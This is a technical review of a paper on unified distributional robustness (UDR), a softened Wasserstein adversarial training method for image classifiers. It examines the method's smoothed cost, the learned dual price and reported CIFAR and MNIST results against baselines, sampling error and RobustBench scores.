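$$\hat c(x, x') = \begin{cases} d(x, x') & \text{if } d(x, x') < \varepsilon,\\[2pt] \varepsilon + \dfrac{d(x, x') - \varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

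The smoothed cost grows by 1 per unit of distance inside the ball and by 1/τ per unit outside. As τ falls to 0, it approaches the truncated cost, and at τ = 1 it is the plain distance. In their main experiments, Bui and colleagues set τ to twice the step size of the attack. On CIFAR-10 this is 4/255, so the cost grows about 64 times as fast outside the ball as inside.

In the two-point example, the smoothing lets the adversary move one example past the radius by leaving the other in place. The steep example's loss rises by 3 per unit of distance and the shallow one's by 1, and the radius and the average budget are both 1. With τ = 0.5, moving both examples by 1 uses the whole budget and raises the average loss by 2. By leaving the shallow example in place, the adversary gives up 1 in loss but frees one unit of budget. That unit moves the steep example another 0.5, which raises its loss by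 another 1.5. The best plan therefore moves only the steep example, by 1.5, and raises the average loss by 4.5/2 = 2.25.

This trade helps the adversary only if 3τ is greater than 1. When τ is below 1/3, the penalty for distance outside the ball is too large, and the adversary returns to the hard-ball answer.

| τ | Steep example moves | Shallow example moves | Optimal λ | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
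| near 0 (truncated cost) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 (plain distance) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the optimal λ is at least 3τ for every τ > 0, so λ = 0 is never optimal. With the smoothed cost, setting λ = 0 removes the penalty on perturbations, so nothing keeps the adversary near the original input.

The same rule applies with more examples. The adversary moves budget from one example to another only if the second example's loss rises outside its ball more than 1/τ times as fast as the first's. A ratio of 64 is large but possible. The cross-entropy changes with the logit of the correct class at a rate of $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. This rate is 0.7 when $p_y = 0.3$ and 0.01 when $p_y = 0.99$, a ratio of 70.

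The effect on the objective is still small. Suppose that moving an input by a distance t never raises the risk function g by more than Lt. At λ = Lτ, no move beyond the ball then gains more than it costs. The steps of the recovery proof give

$$M \;\le\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \hat F(\lambda) \;\le\; M + L\tau\varepsilon,$$

where M is the pointwise adversarial loss and $\hat F$ is the dual objective with the smoothed cost. The largest possible excess is what the adversary would gain by moving every input a further τε at the steepest rate. On CIFAR-10, τε is an eighth of one brightness level.

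### The training algorithm

For each batch, Bui and colleagues go through three stages.

1. They attack each input, starting from a copy with uniform noise between −ε and ε added to every pixel. Each step pushes the copy uphill on the risk function and then pulls it back towards the original:
$$u = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\, g(x^t, x, y)\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = u - \alpha\lambda\,\nabla_{x'}\,\hat c(u, x).$$
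After the last step they clip the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the attack takes ten steps with α = 2/255.

2. They update the dual price from the average cost of the N perturbations $\hat x_i$ in the batch, with a learning rate r:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - r\Big(\varepsilon - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat c(\hat x_i, x_i)\Big).$$
If the perturbations cost less than the budget on average, λ falls and the next attack can go further. If they cost more, λ rises.

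3. They take an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights, using g at the perturbed inputs.

Unlike PGD, this attack has no projection step. Instead, the penalty pulls each pixel back toward its original value. Bui and colleagues describe this pull as a projection onto a "soft ball" whose size depends on λ and τ. For CIFAR-10 they compute it from half the squared Euclidean distance, so it is proportional to the pixel's offset from its original value. With λ = 1, one step removes less than 1% of the offset if the pixel is inside the ball. If the pixel is outside, the factor 1/τ strengthens the pull so much that one step removes half of the offset.

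Plain gradient ascent on the objective would use the raw gradient of g instead of its sign. Bui and colleagues found that on MNIST the gradient of the cost was about 600 times larger than that of the risk function. The cost gradient therefore dominated the updates, and the resulting attacks were too weak to be useful in training. Taking the sign of g's gradient fixed this by giving every pixel with a nonzero gradient a step of size α.

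However, taking the gradient's sign also discards how fast the loss rises, which an adversary needs to know to divide a budget among examples. In the two-point example, both examples get the same push at every step and face the same λ. If they start from the same offset, they move equally far for any λ, so the algorithm can't reach the solution in which only the steep example moves. On real images, perturbation sizes can still differ because some gradients change direction during the attack or vanish.

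The paper is also inconsistent about where it applies the sign function. The main text applies it to the gradient of the cost, while the pseudocode and the appendix apply it to the gradient of g, as above. Taking the sign of the cost gradient would remove the factor 1/τ, so the pull would be no stronger outside the ball than inside.

Another departure is that, on CIFAR-10, the attack uses the squared Euclidean distance but the update of λ uses the maximum norm. The update is a gradient step on the dual objective only if both stages use the same cost and the attack finds the true maximum, so here it is at best a heuristic.

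For MNIST, Bui and colleagues use the maximum norm in both places. Its gradient is nonzero only at the pixel that has moved furthest, so each step pulls back one pixel, and the attack's 40 steps can pull back at most 40 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Any other pixel can end up as much as 0.7 from its original value, although ε is 0.3. The paper reports no perturbation sizes for MNIST.

### The information in a learned λ

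The claim that a learned λ carries global information into each attack is partly right for the exact problem with the smoothed cost. The optimal λ depends on the losses of all the examples, and in the two-point example the steep one can make λ large enough that the shallow one doesn't move. But once λ is set, the attack on each example depends only on λ and that example, so a method with a fixed λ would find the same perturbations if it used the same value. Learning λ avoids having to search for that value and, when it works, keeps the average cost near the chosen budget as the network changes.

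The algorithm updates λ using only the average cost of the perturbations in the batch, and a change in λ strengthens or weakens the penalty on every example. λ therefore works more like a common radius that adjusts during training than like a way of allocating the perturbation budget to the examples where it would raise the loss most.

Sinha and colleagues showed that if the loss is smooth and the cost strongly convex, a large enough λ makes the inner problem strongly concave, so gradient ascent can find the true worst case instead of a local maximum. An algorithm that lets λ fall no longer has this guarantee.

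### The three-cluster test

Bui and colleagues built a two-dimensional classification problem to show the benefit of the soft ball. Class A is one cluster centred at (−2, 0) with 10% of the points. Class B has two clusters, one centred at (2, 0) with 50% of the points and one at (6, 0) with 40%. All three have a variance of 0.5 in each direction. They trained one small network with PGD training and another with its UDR version, both on 10,000 points with ε = 1. They attacked both networks using PGD with a radius of 2. Robust accuracy was 82.6% for UDR and 74.5% for PGD training.

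They attribute the difference to the flexibility of the soft ball. Their plots show the attack on a barely trained network behaving as a distributional adversary should. It moves points near the decision boundary further than the hard ball would allow and leaves points in the distant B cluster close to where they started.

The scores are less impressive than they look. Class B has 90% of the points, so if the test set has the same proportions, a classifier that always predicts B gets 90% robust accuracy at any radius. A vertical boundary halfway between A and the nearer B cluster would score 70% at radius 2. Moving that boundary towards A raises the score, because it protects five B points for every A point it loses. If both networks had vertical boundaries, their scores would put those boundaries only about 0.4 apart.

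Larger training perturbations could produce the same shift. At radius 1, the perturbed centres of A and the nearer B cluster are still 2 apart, and the network can separate them. At radius 2 they meet, and the network does better by favouring the larger cluster. PGD training kept every perturbation within 1, while UDR had no projection to enforce that limit, and the test attack used a radius of 2. Bui and colleagues report no PGD-trained network with a larger training radius on this problem, so we can't tell whether the result comes from a better division of the budget or from larger perturbations overall.

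Larger perturbations are the more likely explanation because λ fell to 0 from every starting value on the same synthetic data. It fell more slowly when τ was smaller. Bui and colleagues explain that the average distance was generally below ε, so the update kept lowering λ.

Under a finite cost, an exact adversary would bring λ to 0 only if the budget were practically unlimited, so λ more plausibly reached 0 because the approximate attack left part of the budget unused. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, and with it the only link between examples. The attack then becomes PGD without a projection, limited by its number of steps. This test uses 20 steps of 0.1, so each coordinate can move up to 2 from its random starting point.

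### Perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10

Bui and colleagues also measured the perturbations in their CIFAR-10 training, where ε is 0.031. They list the average pixel change below as the L1 norm, but judging by its size, it must be an average over pixels.

| Attack | Average largest change in an image | Average pixel change | Pixels up to 0.9ε | Pixels from 0.9ε to ε | Pixels from ε to 1.1ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
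| PGD | 0.031 | 0.0270 | 19.7% | 80.3% | 0% |
| UDR, start of training | 0.031 | 0.0278 | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0% |
| UDR, epoch 200 | 0.034 | 0.0301 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 77.9% |

By the end of training, 77.9% of the pixels had perturbations just beyond ε, and none had perturbations beyond 1.1ε. Bui and colleagues conclude that the soft ball had adapted and that the extra freedom helped the attack find better local maxima.

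These sizes don't fit a λ of 0. Without the pull, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves 20 brightness levels in ten steps. Depending on its random start, it ends between 12 and 28 levels from its original value, which is more than 1.1ε (8.8 levels). Since no pixel passed 1.1ε, something else must have limited the attack.

A positive λ could have done so. With the published pull applied pixel by pixel, push and pull balance at an offset of α(2/λ − 1), which is 0.034 when λ is about 0.37. Even then, the match is poor, because pixels that cross ε late in the attack get pulled back inside with too few steps left to cross it again. If every gradient kept its sign, nearly a quarter of the pixels would finish between 0.9ε and ε, compared with 2.6% in the measurements.

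The measured perturbation sizes look more like the result of a hard projection onto a ball whose radius grew from 0.031 to 0.034. The share of pixels perturbed by less than 0.9ε hardly changed, and most of the rest moved together from just inside the old limit to just outside it. But the published algorithm contains no such projection, and the paper describes no other limit, so the cause is unexplained.

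The perturbation sizes also conflict with the explanation for the fall of λ. The largest change averages 0.034, which is above ε, and the corresponding smoothed cost averages about 0.2, roughly six times the budget. The update should therefore raise λ. The average pixel change of 0.0301 is below ε, so λ would fall if the code used it, but Bui and colleagues state that the update uses the maximum norm.

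By the end of training, the perturbations were also outside the set that the objective allows. For τ up to 1, the smoothed cost is never smaller than the distance, so every distribution in the Wasserstein ball has an average distance of at most ε, and the perturbations exceeded that limit. Any gain in robustness might still be real, but it would not come from solving the stated Wasserstein problem.

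If Wasserstein robust training and PGD training use similar perturbations, one would expect them to share weaknesses. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that robustness on test images began to fall shortly after the first cut in the learning rate as Wasserstein robust training continued. PGD training was already known to have this problem.

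### The choice of τ and the size of the ball

In tests on CIFAR-10, very small values of τ hardly improved robustness to a PGD attack, and large ones reduced clean accuracy, to 68.7% at τ = 1. Both results are consistent with τ mainly controlling how far the attack can move an input. A small τ makes the pull outside the ball so strong that the attack resembles PGD. At τ = 1, the pull is no stronger outside the ball than inside, so the network trains on much larger perturbations.

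To check whether a larger radius explains UDR's benefit, Bui and colleagues ran PGD training with ε = 0.034, the average perturbation size that UDR had reached. Averaged over several attack strengths, this gave only about a quarter of UDR's improvement, and ε = 0.037 gave none. They also tried a fixed radius of 16 brightness levels and schedules that moved gradually between 8 and 16 levels from epoch 20 to epoch 70, but none outperformed UDR. The final radius alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. However, none of the schedules followed the path of UDR's perturbations, which grew from 8 levels to less than 9.

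## Did the softened losses make image classifiers more robust?

Bui and colleagues trained image classifiers with PGD training, TRADES and MART, and with a UDR version of each that uses the smoothed cost. The UDR version had higher accuracy under AutoAttack in all twelve reported comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the gain averaged 1.3 percentage points with a small network and 0.7 with a large one. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance, because Bui and colleagues give one score per method and mention no repeated training runs. Some of their other tests show far larger gains, but those tests measure robustness less reliably.

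### Accuracy under AutoAttack

The main comparison used a small convolutional network on MNIST and the 18-layer ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The perturbation radius was 0.3 on MNIST, 8 brightness levels (0.031) on CIFAR-10 and only 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Bui and colleagues ran a 200-step PGD attack on all 10,000 test images and AutoAttack on 1,000 of them. Each cell below gives the standard method's score, then its UDR version's score, in percent.

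| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD training | 99.4, 99.5 | 94.0, 94.3 | 88.9, 90.0 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.4, 99.4 | 95.1, 96.9 | 90.9, 92.2 |
| MNIST | MART | 99.3, 99.3 | 94.7, 96.0 | 90.6, 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 86.4, 86.4 | 46.0, 48.9 | 42.5, 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.8, 84.4 | 51.9, 53.6 | 49.1, 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 81.9, 80.1 | 53.3, 54.1 | 48.2, 49.1 |
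| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 72.4, 73.5 | 41.7, 45.1 | 39.3, 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 68.1, 69.6 | 49.7, 49.9 | 46.7, 47.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 68.1, 67.5 | 49.8, 52.0 | 44.8, 48.5 |

Bui and colleagues write that UDR improves on PGD training by over 3% against every attack on both CIFAR datasets. In their results, only the gain against the PGD attack on CIFAR-100 is that large, at 3.4 points.

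The attack radius used for CIFAR-100 is less than a third of the usual one. When the training and the PGD attack were repeated at a radius of 8 brightness levels, UDR raised accuracy under attack from 22.8% to 26.5% for PGD training, but only from 30.3% to 30.8% for TRADES and from 32.0% to 32.3% for MART. The paper gives no AutoAttack scores for these networks.

For CIFAR-10, they also trained WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels per layer, and ran AutoAttack on the full test set.

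| Method | Clean, standard and UDR | AutoAttack, standard and UDR | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93, 84.60 | 52.12, 52.98 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 85.70, 84.93 | 53.82, 54.45 | 0.63 |
| PGD training with AWP | 85.57, 85.51 | 53.91, 54.40 | 0.49 |

On ResNet-18, UDR raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of TRADES. On the larger network, it raised robust accuracy by 0.63 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.77 points. Increasing β in ordinary TRADES also improves robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, but Bui and colleagues do not report a run with a larger β for comparison.

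### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, adds a maximum over changes v to the network's weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v \in V}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\theta+v}(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

The set V limits the change in each layer's weights to a small fraction of their overall size. In each training step, the algorithm perturbs the inputs, then searches for a weight change v that further raises the loss on them. The optimizer computes the gradient at θ + v but applies the update to θ. This favours weights whose loss stays low after a small change, and networks with such weights tend to have a smaller drop in accuracy from training images to new ones.

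In Bui and colleagues' experiments, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 1.79 points, twice as much as UDR did. Adding UDR to AWP gave another 0.49 points.

They conclude that UDR with TRADES and UDR with AWP are more robust than methods recently listed on RobustBench, and cite four with scores between 52.86% and 53.51%. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the leaderboard also listed AWP combined with TRADES at 56.17%, 1.7 points above their own best result. They write that this score "might not be used as a reference" but don't explain why. They also report no UDR version of that combination, so it's unclear whether UDR would improve it.

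### Sampling error and repeated runs

A robust accuracy near 45%, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two networks were tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points, nearly as large as UDR's biggest gain on CIFAR-10.

Testing both networks on the same images reduces this error, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let d be the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks withstands the attack, δ the gain and n the number of images. The standard error of the gain is then

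$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}.$$

This is about 1 point when d = 10% and n = 1,000. Bui and colleagues don't report d, but we can calculate how small d would have to be for each gain to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Network | Method | Gain under AutoAttack | Test images | Significant if d is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 2.3 | 1,000 | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 0.8 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
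| ResNet-18 | MART | 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 0.86 | 10,000 | 19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 0.63 | 10,000 | 10% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training with AWP | 0.49 | 10,000 | 6% |

The ResNet-18 gains for TRADES and MART are almost certainly within sampling error. They are 8 and 9 images out of 1,000, and two separately trained networks usually disagree on far more than 2% of attacked images. The gains over PGD training could well be significant on both networks.

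Even a significant result here would show only that one trained network is more robust than another, because retraining with the same method and a different random seed also changes the score. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times at each of several values of β. Under AutoAttack, they report 24.40 ± 0.12% for β = 6 and 22.86 ± 0.92% for β = 3. If those spreads are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and the WideResNet gains fall within that range.

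The fact that all twelve comparisons favour UDR is better evidence than any single gain. If UDR made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen only once in 4,096 times. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share test images. Bui and colleagues also chose τ after seeing its effect on CIFAR-10 and describe no separate validation set. For TRADES and MART, they took β from the original papers. This difference in tuning could favour UDR in every comparison.

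### The strength of the baselines

On ResNet-18, PGD training included the cross-entropy on clean images, a term that favours clean accuracy over robustness. For WideResNet, Bui and colleagues dropped this term from both PGD training and its UDR version to match the robust accuracy on RobustBench. With this stronger baseline, UDR's gain over PGD training under AutoAttack fell from 2.3 to 0.86 points. The network, the training schedule and the number of test images also changed, so removing the clean term may explain only part of the drop.

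The length of training may also be a problem. The ResNet-18 runs cut the learning rate at epochs 75, 90 and 100 and continued to epoch 200. Robustness on test images often declines during such a long final phase, as Liu and colleagues found for Wasserstein robust training. Bui and colleagues don't state whether they tested the final network or an earlier, more robust one. If they tested the final one, UDR may have gained by overfitting more slowly, and stopping the baselines early might have given them the same gain.

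Phan, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, left less time for this decline by cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 and stopping training at 110. Their paper, which shares three authors with the UDR paper, tests a different method on CIFAR-10. They ran their attacks on all 10,000 test images and checked that their PGD training and TRADES baselines reproduced published scores.

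The UDR version of MART uses a different attack from the original as well as a softer cost. If the baseline was the original method, either change could have produced the gain.

In the control runs, which used PGD training at slightly larger radii, the best average gain was 0.75 points, compared with 3.08 for UDR. These runs also suggest how much a single run can vary. Under the standard 8-level attack, PGD training scored 46.0% at a training radius of 0.031, 46.7% at 0.034 and 44.9% at 0.037. The last two radii differ by less than one brightness level, which seems too little to explain a 1.8-point drop, so some of that drop is probably noise. UDR scored 48.9%, well above all three. Bui and colleagues don't report AutoAttack scores for these controls or a similar control for TRADES or MART.

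### The fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues

Bui and colleagues also trained networks with the fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues and concluded that it performed poorly. On MNIST, its accuracy was 91.8% on clean images, 27.1% under PGD and 4.5% under AutoAttack. They matched the original paper's results on its small network but found the method much less effective on larger networks.

A mismatch between training and testing may partly explain this failure. The guarantee for the fixed-λ method requires a strongly convex transport cost. The maximum norm isn't strongly convex, but all these test attacks use it to limit perturbations.

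On CIFAR-10 the method did better than the main comparison suggests. Lowering λ makes perturbations cheaper, which gave more robust but less accurate networks:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| Fixed λ = 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Fixed λ = 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| PGD training | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| UDR version of PGD training | 86.4% | 44.8% |

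Bui and colleagues used the λ = 0.5 network in their summary. At λ = 0.1, the fixed-λ method was slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 than the UDR version of PGD training, but its clean accuracy was almost 15 points lower.

### An independent run of the UDR code

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, ran the published code for the UDR version of PGD training as a baseline for their own method. On CIFAR-10 they got 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.6 points higher than Bui and colleagues had reported. Clean accuracy was 81.7%, 4.7 points lower than Bui and colleagues' figure.

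The new result therefore lies at a different point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Leaving out the clean cross-entropy, as Bui and colleagues did for WideResNet, could shift results in this direction. The published scores of the standard methods are just as good at nearly the same clean accuracy. TRADES had 49.1% under AutoAttack with 80.8% clean accuracy, and MART had 48.2% with 81.9%.

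In Birrell and Ebrahimi's table, UDR is 5.9 points ahead of PGD training under AutoAttack. This is not an independent measurement of UDR's benefit, because they copied the scores of the standard methods, including PGD training, from the UDR paper. A proper replication would train both methods with the same code and settings, preferably several times.

### Transferred attacks and the C&W attack

Bui and colleagues also attacked each network with perturbed images made for a different network. Such a transferred attack doesn't use the tested network's gradients, so hiding them isn't enough to stop it. The softened losses raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points for PGD training, 1.8 for TRADES and 1.0 for MART. Bui and colleagues don't name the dataset.

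These results are some evidence that UDR does more than obstruct gradient-based attacks. Higher clean accuracy could explain part of TRADES's gain, because transferred attacks are weak and leave many images almost as easy to classify as before. It can't explain MART's gain, because the UDR version of MART had lower clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack gave larger differences. It has no fixed perturbation radius. For an input x with correct label y and logits Z, it searches for a change δ that minimizes

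$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne y} Z_k(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small in Euclidean distance, and the second falls to zero once another class scores higher than the correct one. A larger c gives more weight to fooling the network. With c = 0.5, UDR raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 40.85% to 47.31% with PGD training, from 47.65% to 49.14% with TRADES, and from 49.91% to 54.44% with PGD training plus AWP. Averaged over three values of c, the gains were 5.25, 1.92 and 4.91 points, respectively.

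However, a fixed c makes the scores depend on the scale of the logits. Halving all the logits has the same effect on this objective as halving c, but doesn't change the network's decisions. The original C&W attack avoids much of this problem by searching for a suitable c for each image, but Bui and colleagues list only the fixed values 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

A modest difference in logit scale would be enough to explain the gain over PGD training. The PGD-trained network scored 40.85% at c = 0.5, 25.90% at c = 0.7 and 12.95% at c = 1.0. Interpolating between these scores suggests that making its logits about a tenth smaller would match the UDR scores at the two larger values of c. Bui and colleagues don't report the size of the logits, so we can't tell from the C&W results how much of the gain is real. Under AutoAttack, which includes a loss that this scaling doesn't affect, the same two networks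 differed by only 0.86 points.

### MNIST at larger radii

UDR's most striking results are on MNIST. Bui and colleagues trained at a nominal radius of 0.3, then raised the radius of a PGD test attack to 0.425. The table also includes the AutoAttack scores at 0.3.

| Method | AutoAttack, 0.3 | PGD, 0.3 | PGD, 0.35 | PGD, 0.4 | PGD, 0.425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.9% | 94.0% | 21.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
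| UDR version | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.1% | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| TRADES | 90.9% | 95.5% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| UDR version | 92.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| MART | 90.6% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| UDR version | 92.3% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 88.8% | 37.7% |

The average gain over the six radii Bui and colleagues tested was 32 points for PGD training, 58 for TRADES and 56 for MART. They take this as evidence that UDR generalizes better to attacks stronger than those used in training.

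Larger training perturbations are a simpler explanation. On MNIST, the soft penalty pulls back only one pixel per step, so the UDR networks probably trained on many perturbations well beyond 0.3, while the standard methods never exceeded that limit. Separating the two explanations would require a standard network trained at a larger limit, such as 0.4, but Bui and colleagues don't report one.

PGD also overestimates the robustness of these networks. Any perturbation allowed at radius 0.3 is also allowed at 0.4, so a network can't be more robust at the larger radius. Yet the UDR version of TRADES scored 94.5% under PGD at 0.4 and only 92.2% under AutoAttack at 0.3. The AutoAttack score comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 2.3-point gap.

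The overestimate could be much larger at high radii. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network that rounds each pixel to black or white at 0.5 can remove perturbations of up to almost 0.5. This would be a real defence, but rounding also leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow, so testing with PGD alone can't distinguish a network that removes every perturbation from one that still has weak points.

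An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish these cases. The gradient-free attack in *Square Attack* (2019), which later became part of AutoAttack, reduced the robust accuracy of a public TRADES benchmark model to 92.58%, lower than an earlier gradient-based attack had. Bui and colleagues report no AutoAttack or Square Attack scores on MNIST above radius 0.3.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

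PGD can give a misleading score even when nobody has designed a network to hide its gradients. Li and colleagues found that ordinary TRADES training sometimes produces this effect by chance. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8 brightness levels with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the resulting networks looked like this:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
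|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network appears more robust than the other under PGD, but under AutoAttack its robust accuracy is only about half the other's. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is much more successful than PGD, which suggests that the network's gradients lead PGD in the wrong direction.

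Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the TRADES penalty. Training can lower this penalty by making the network stable throughout the ball, or by making the loss surface so jagged that the attack fails to find harmful perturbations. In the unstable runs, training accuracy was sometimes higher on perturbed images than on clean ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify.

They detected the change by measuring how much further the loss could rise, to a first approximation, from the attack's final point $x^k$:

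$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \big\langle x' - x^k,\ \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p(x^k), y)\big\rangle.$$

A value near zero means that following the gradient gives no further improvement within the ball. In the unstable runs, this value rose sharply while the PGD score hardly changed. Some runs recovered without help. For others, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever the value crossed a threshold. This raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as in stable runs. AWP didn't solve the problem.

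A run counted as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, this happened in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, it happened in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3 or 6.

Bui and colleagues used β = 6 for TRADES on both CIFAR datasets, so this instability probably didn't affect those comparisons much. The WideResNet scores support this, since UDR didn't widen the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for TRADES. On MNIST, however, Bui and colleagues used β = 1. Li and colleagues didn't study MNIST, but they found the most misleading scores under the same conditions, a low β and a test that relies on PGD.

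### UDR and the RobustBench leaderboard

To track real progress in robustness, RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers using AutoAttack at a radius of 8 brightness levels. The listed methods differ in their losses, training data and network size, and the last two often have larger effects than UDR's gains.

Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older, undated version of the ranking. In it, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with 10 million extra synthetic images scores 60.27%, compared with 54.45% for the best UDR network of the same architecture. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50%, which is 8.6 points above the best UDR result on ResNet-18. AWP with extra training data scores 60.04%, compared with 56.17% for the version that Bui and colleagues cite. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because the training also differs in other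 ways.

Larger networks have raised the scores further. A partial list on CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page gives 71.1% for a 2023 method by Peng and colleagues, 70.7% for a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, and 66.1% for a 2021 method by Gowal and colleagues. All three use WideResNet-70-16, which has about twice as many layers as the network in the UDR experiments and is 1.6 times as wide. The list includes no method published after 2023, so the best score in 2026 is at least 71.1% and may be well above it.

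## What happens when all examples share one perturbation budget?

UDR limits the adversary's average perturbation across images, but its attack divides this budget poorly because it takes steps of the same size on every image. In 2023, Bai and colleagues used a small-budget approximation to derive a rule for dividing the budget. An attack using this rule cut the average accuracy of leading RobustBench networks to 45.5%, compared with 57.7% under AutoAttack. Two years later, they used the attack to fine-tune five pretrained networks with a TRADES-type loss. All five became more accurate under the shared-budget attack, but three became less accurate under a pointwise attack. Results from another group's stronger attack suggest that all the shared-budget accuracy scores are too high.

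### The first-order formula

Let ρ limit the p-Wasserstein distance between the data and the perturbed data. The adversary may then move the examples by any distances whose average p-th power is at most $\rho^p$. Write V(ρ) for the worst expected loss. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, worked out how V begins to grow as ρ rises from zero. For a fixed classifier, their result is

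$$V(\rho) = V(0) + \rho\,\Upsilon + o(\rho), \qquad \Upsilon = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The term o(ρ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with ρ as ρ shrinks. The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. If the maximum norm measures distance, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the adversary can change every pixel by the full amount at once.

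To derive the formula for a finite data set, treat the loss as linear around each example and let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the gradient at example i. Moving this example by a distance $t_i$ raises its loss by at most $t_i g_i$. Hölder's inequality then bounds the average rise:

$$\frac1n\sum_i t_i g_i \;\le\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^q\Big)^{1/q} \;\le\; \rho\,\Upsilon.$$

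Both inequalities become equalities when the adversary spends its whole budget and makes $t_i^p$ proportional to $g_i^q$. This fixes the length of every move:

$$t_i = \rho\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1} = \rho\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

Each example moves in the direction that raises its loss fastest, which in the maximum norm is the sign of the gradient.

At p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so every example moves by ρ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with perturbation radius ρ. For finite p, examples with larger gradients move further. At p = 2 the distance is proportional to the gradient norm, and as p falls towards 1, nearly all of the shared budget goes to the examples with the largest gradients.

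For the two points with slopes 3 and 1 and a budget of 1, the formula gives these moves:

| p | q | Steep example moves | Shallow example moves | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 1 | ∞ | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The results are exact here because both losses rise at a constant rate. At p = 2, the formula also gives the optimal dual variable, Υ/(2ρ) = 1.12, without a search. This matches the earlier calculation from the dual.

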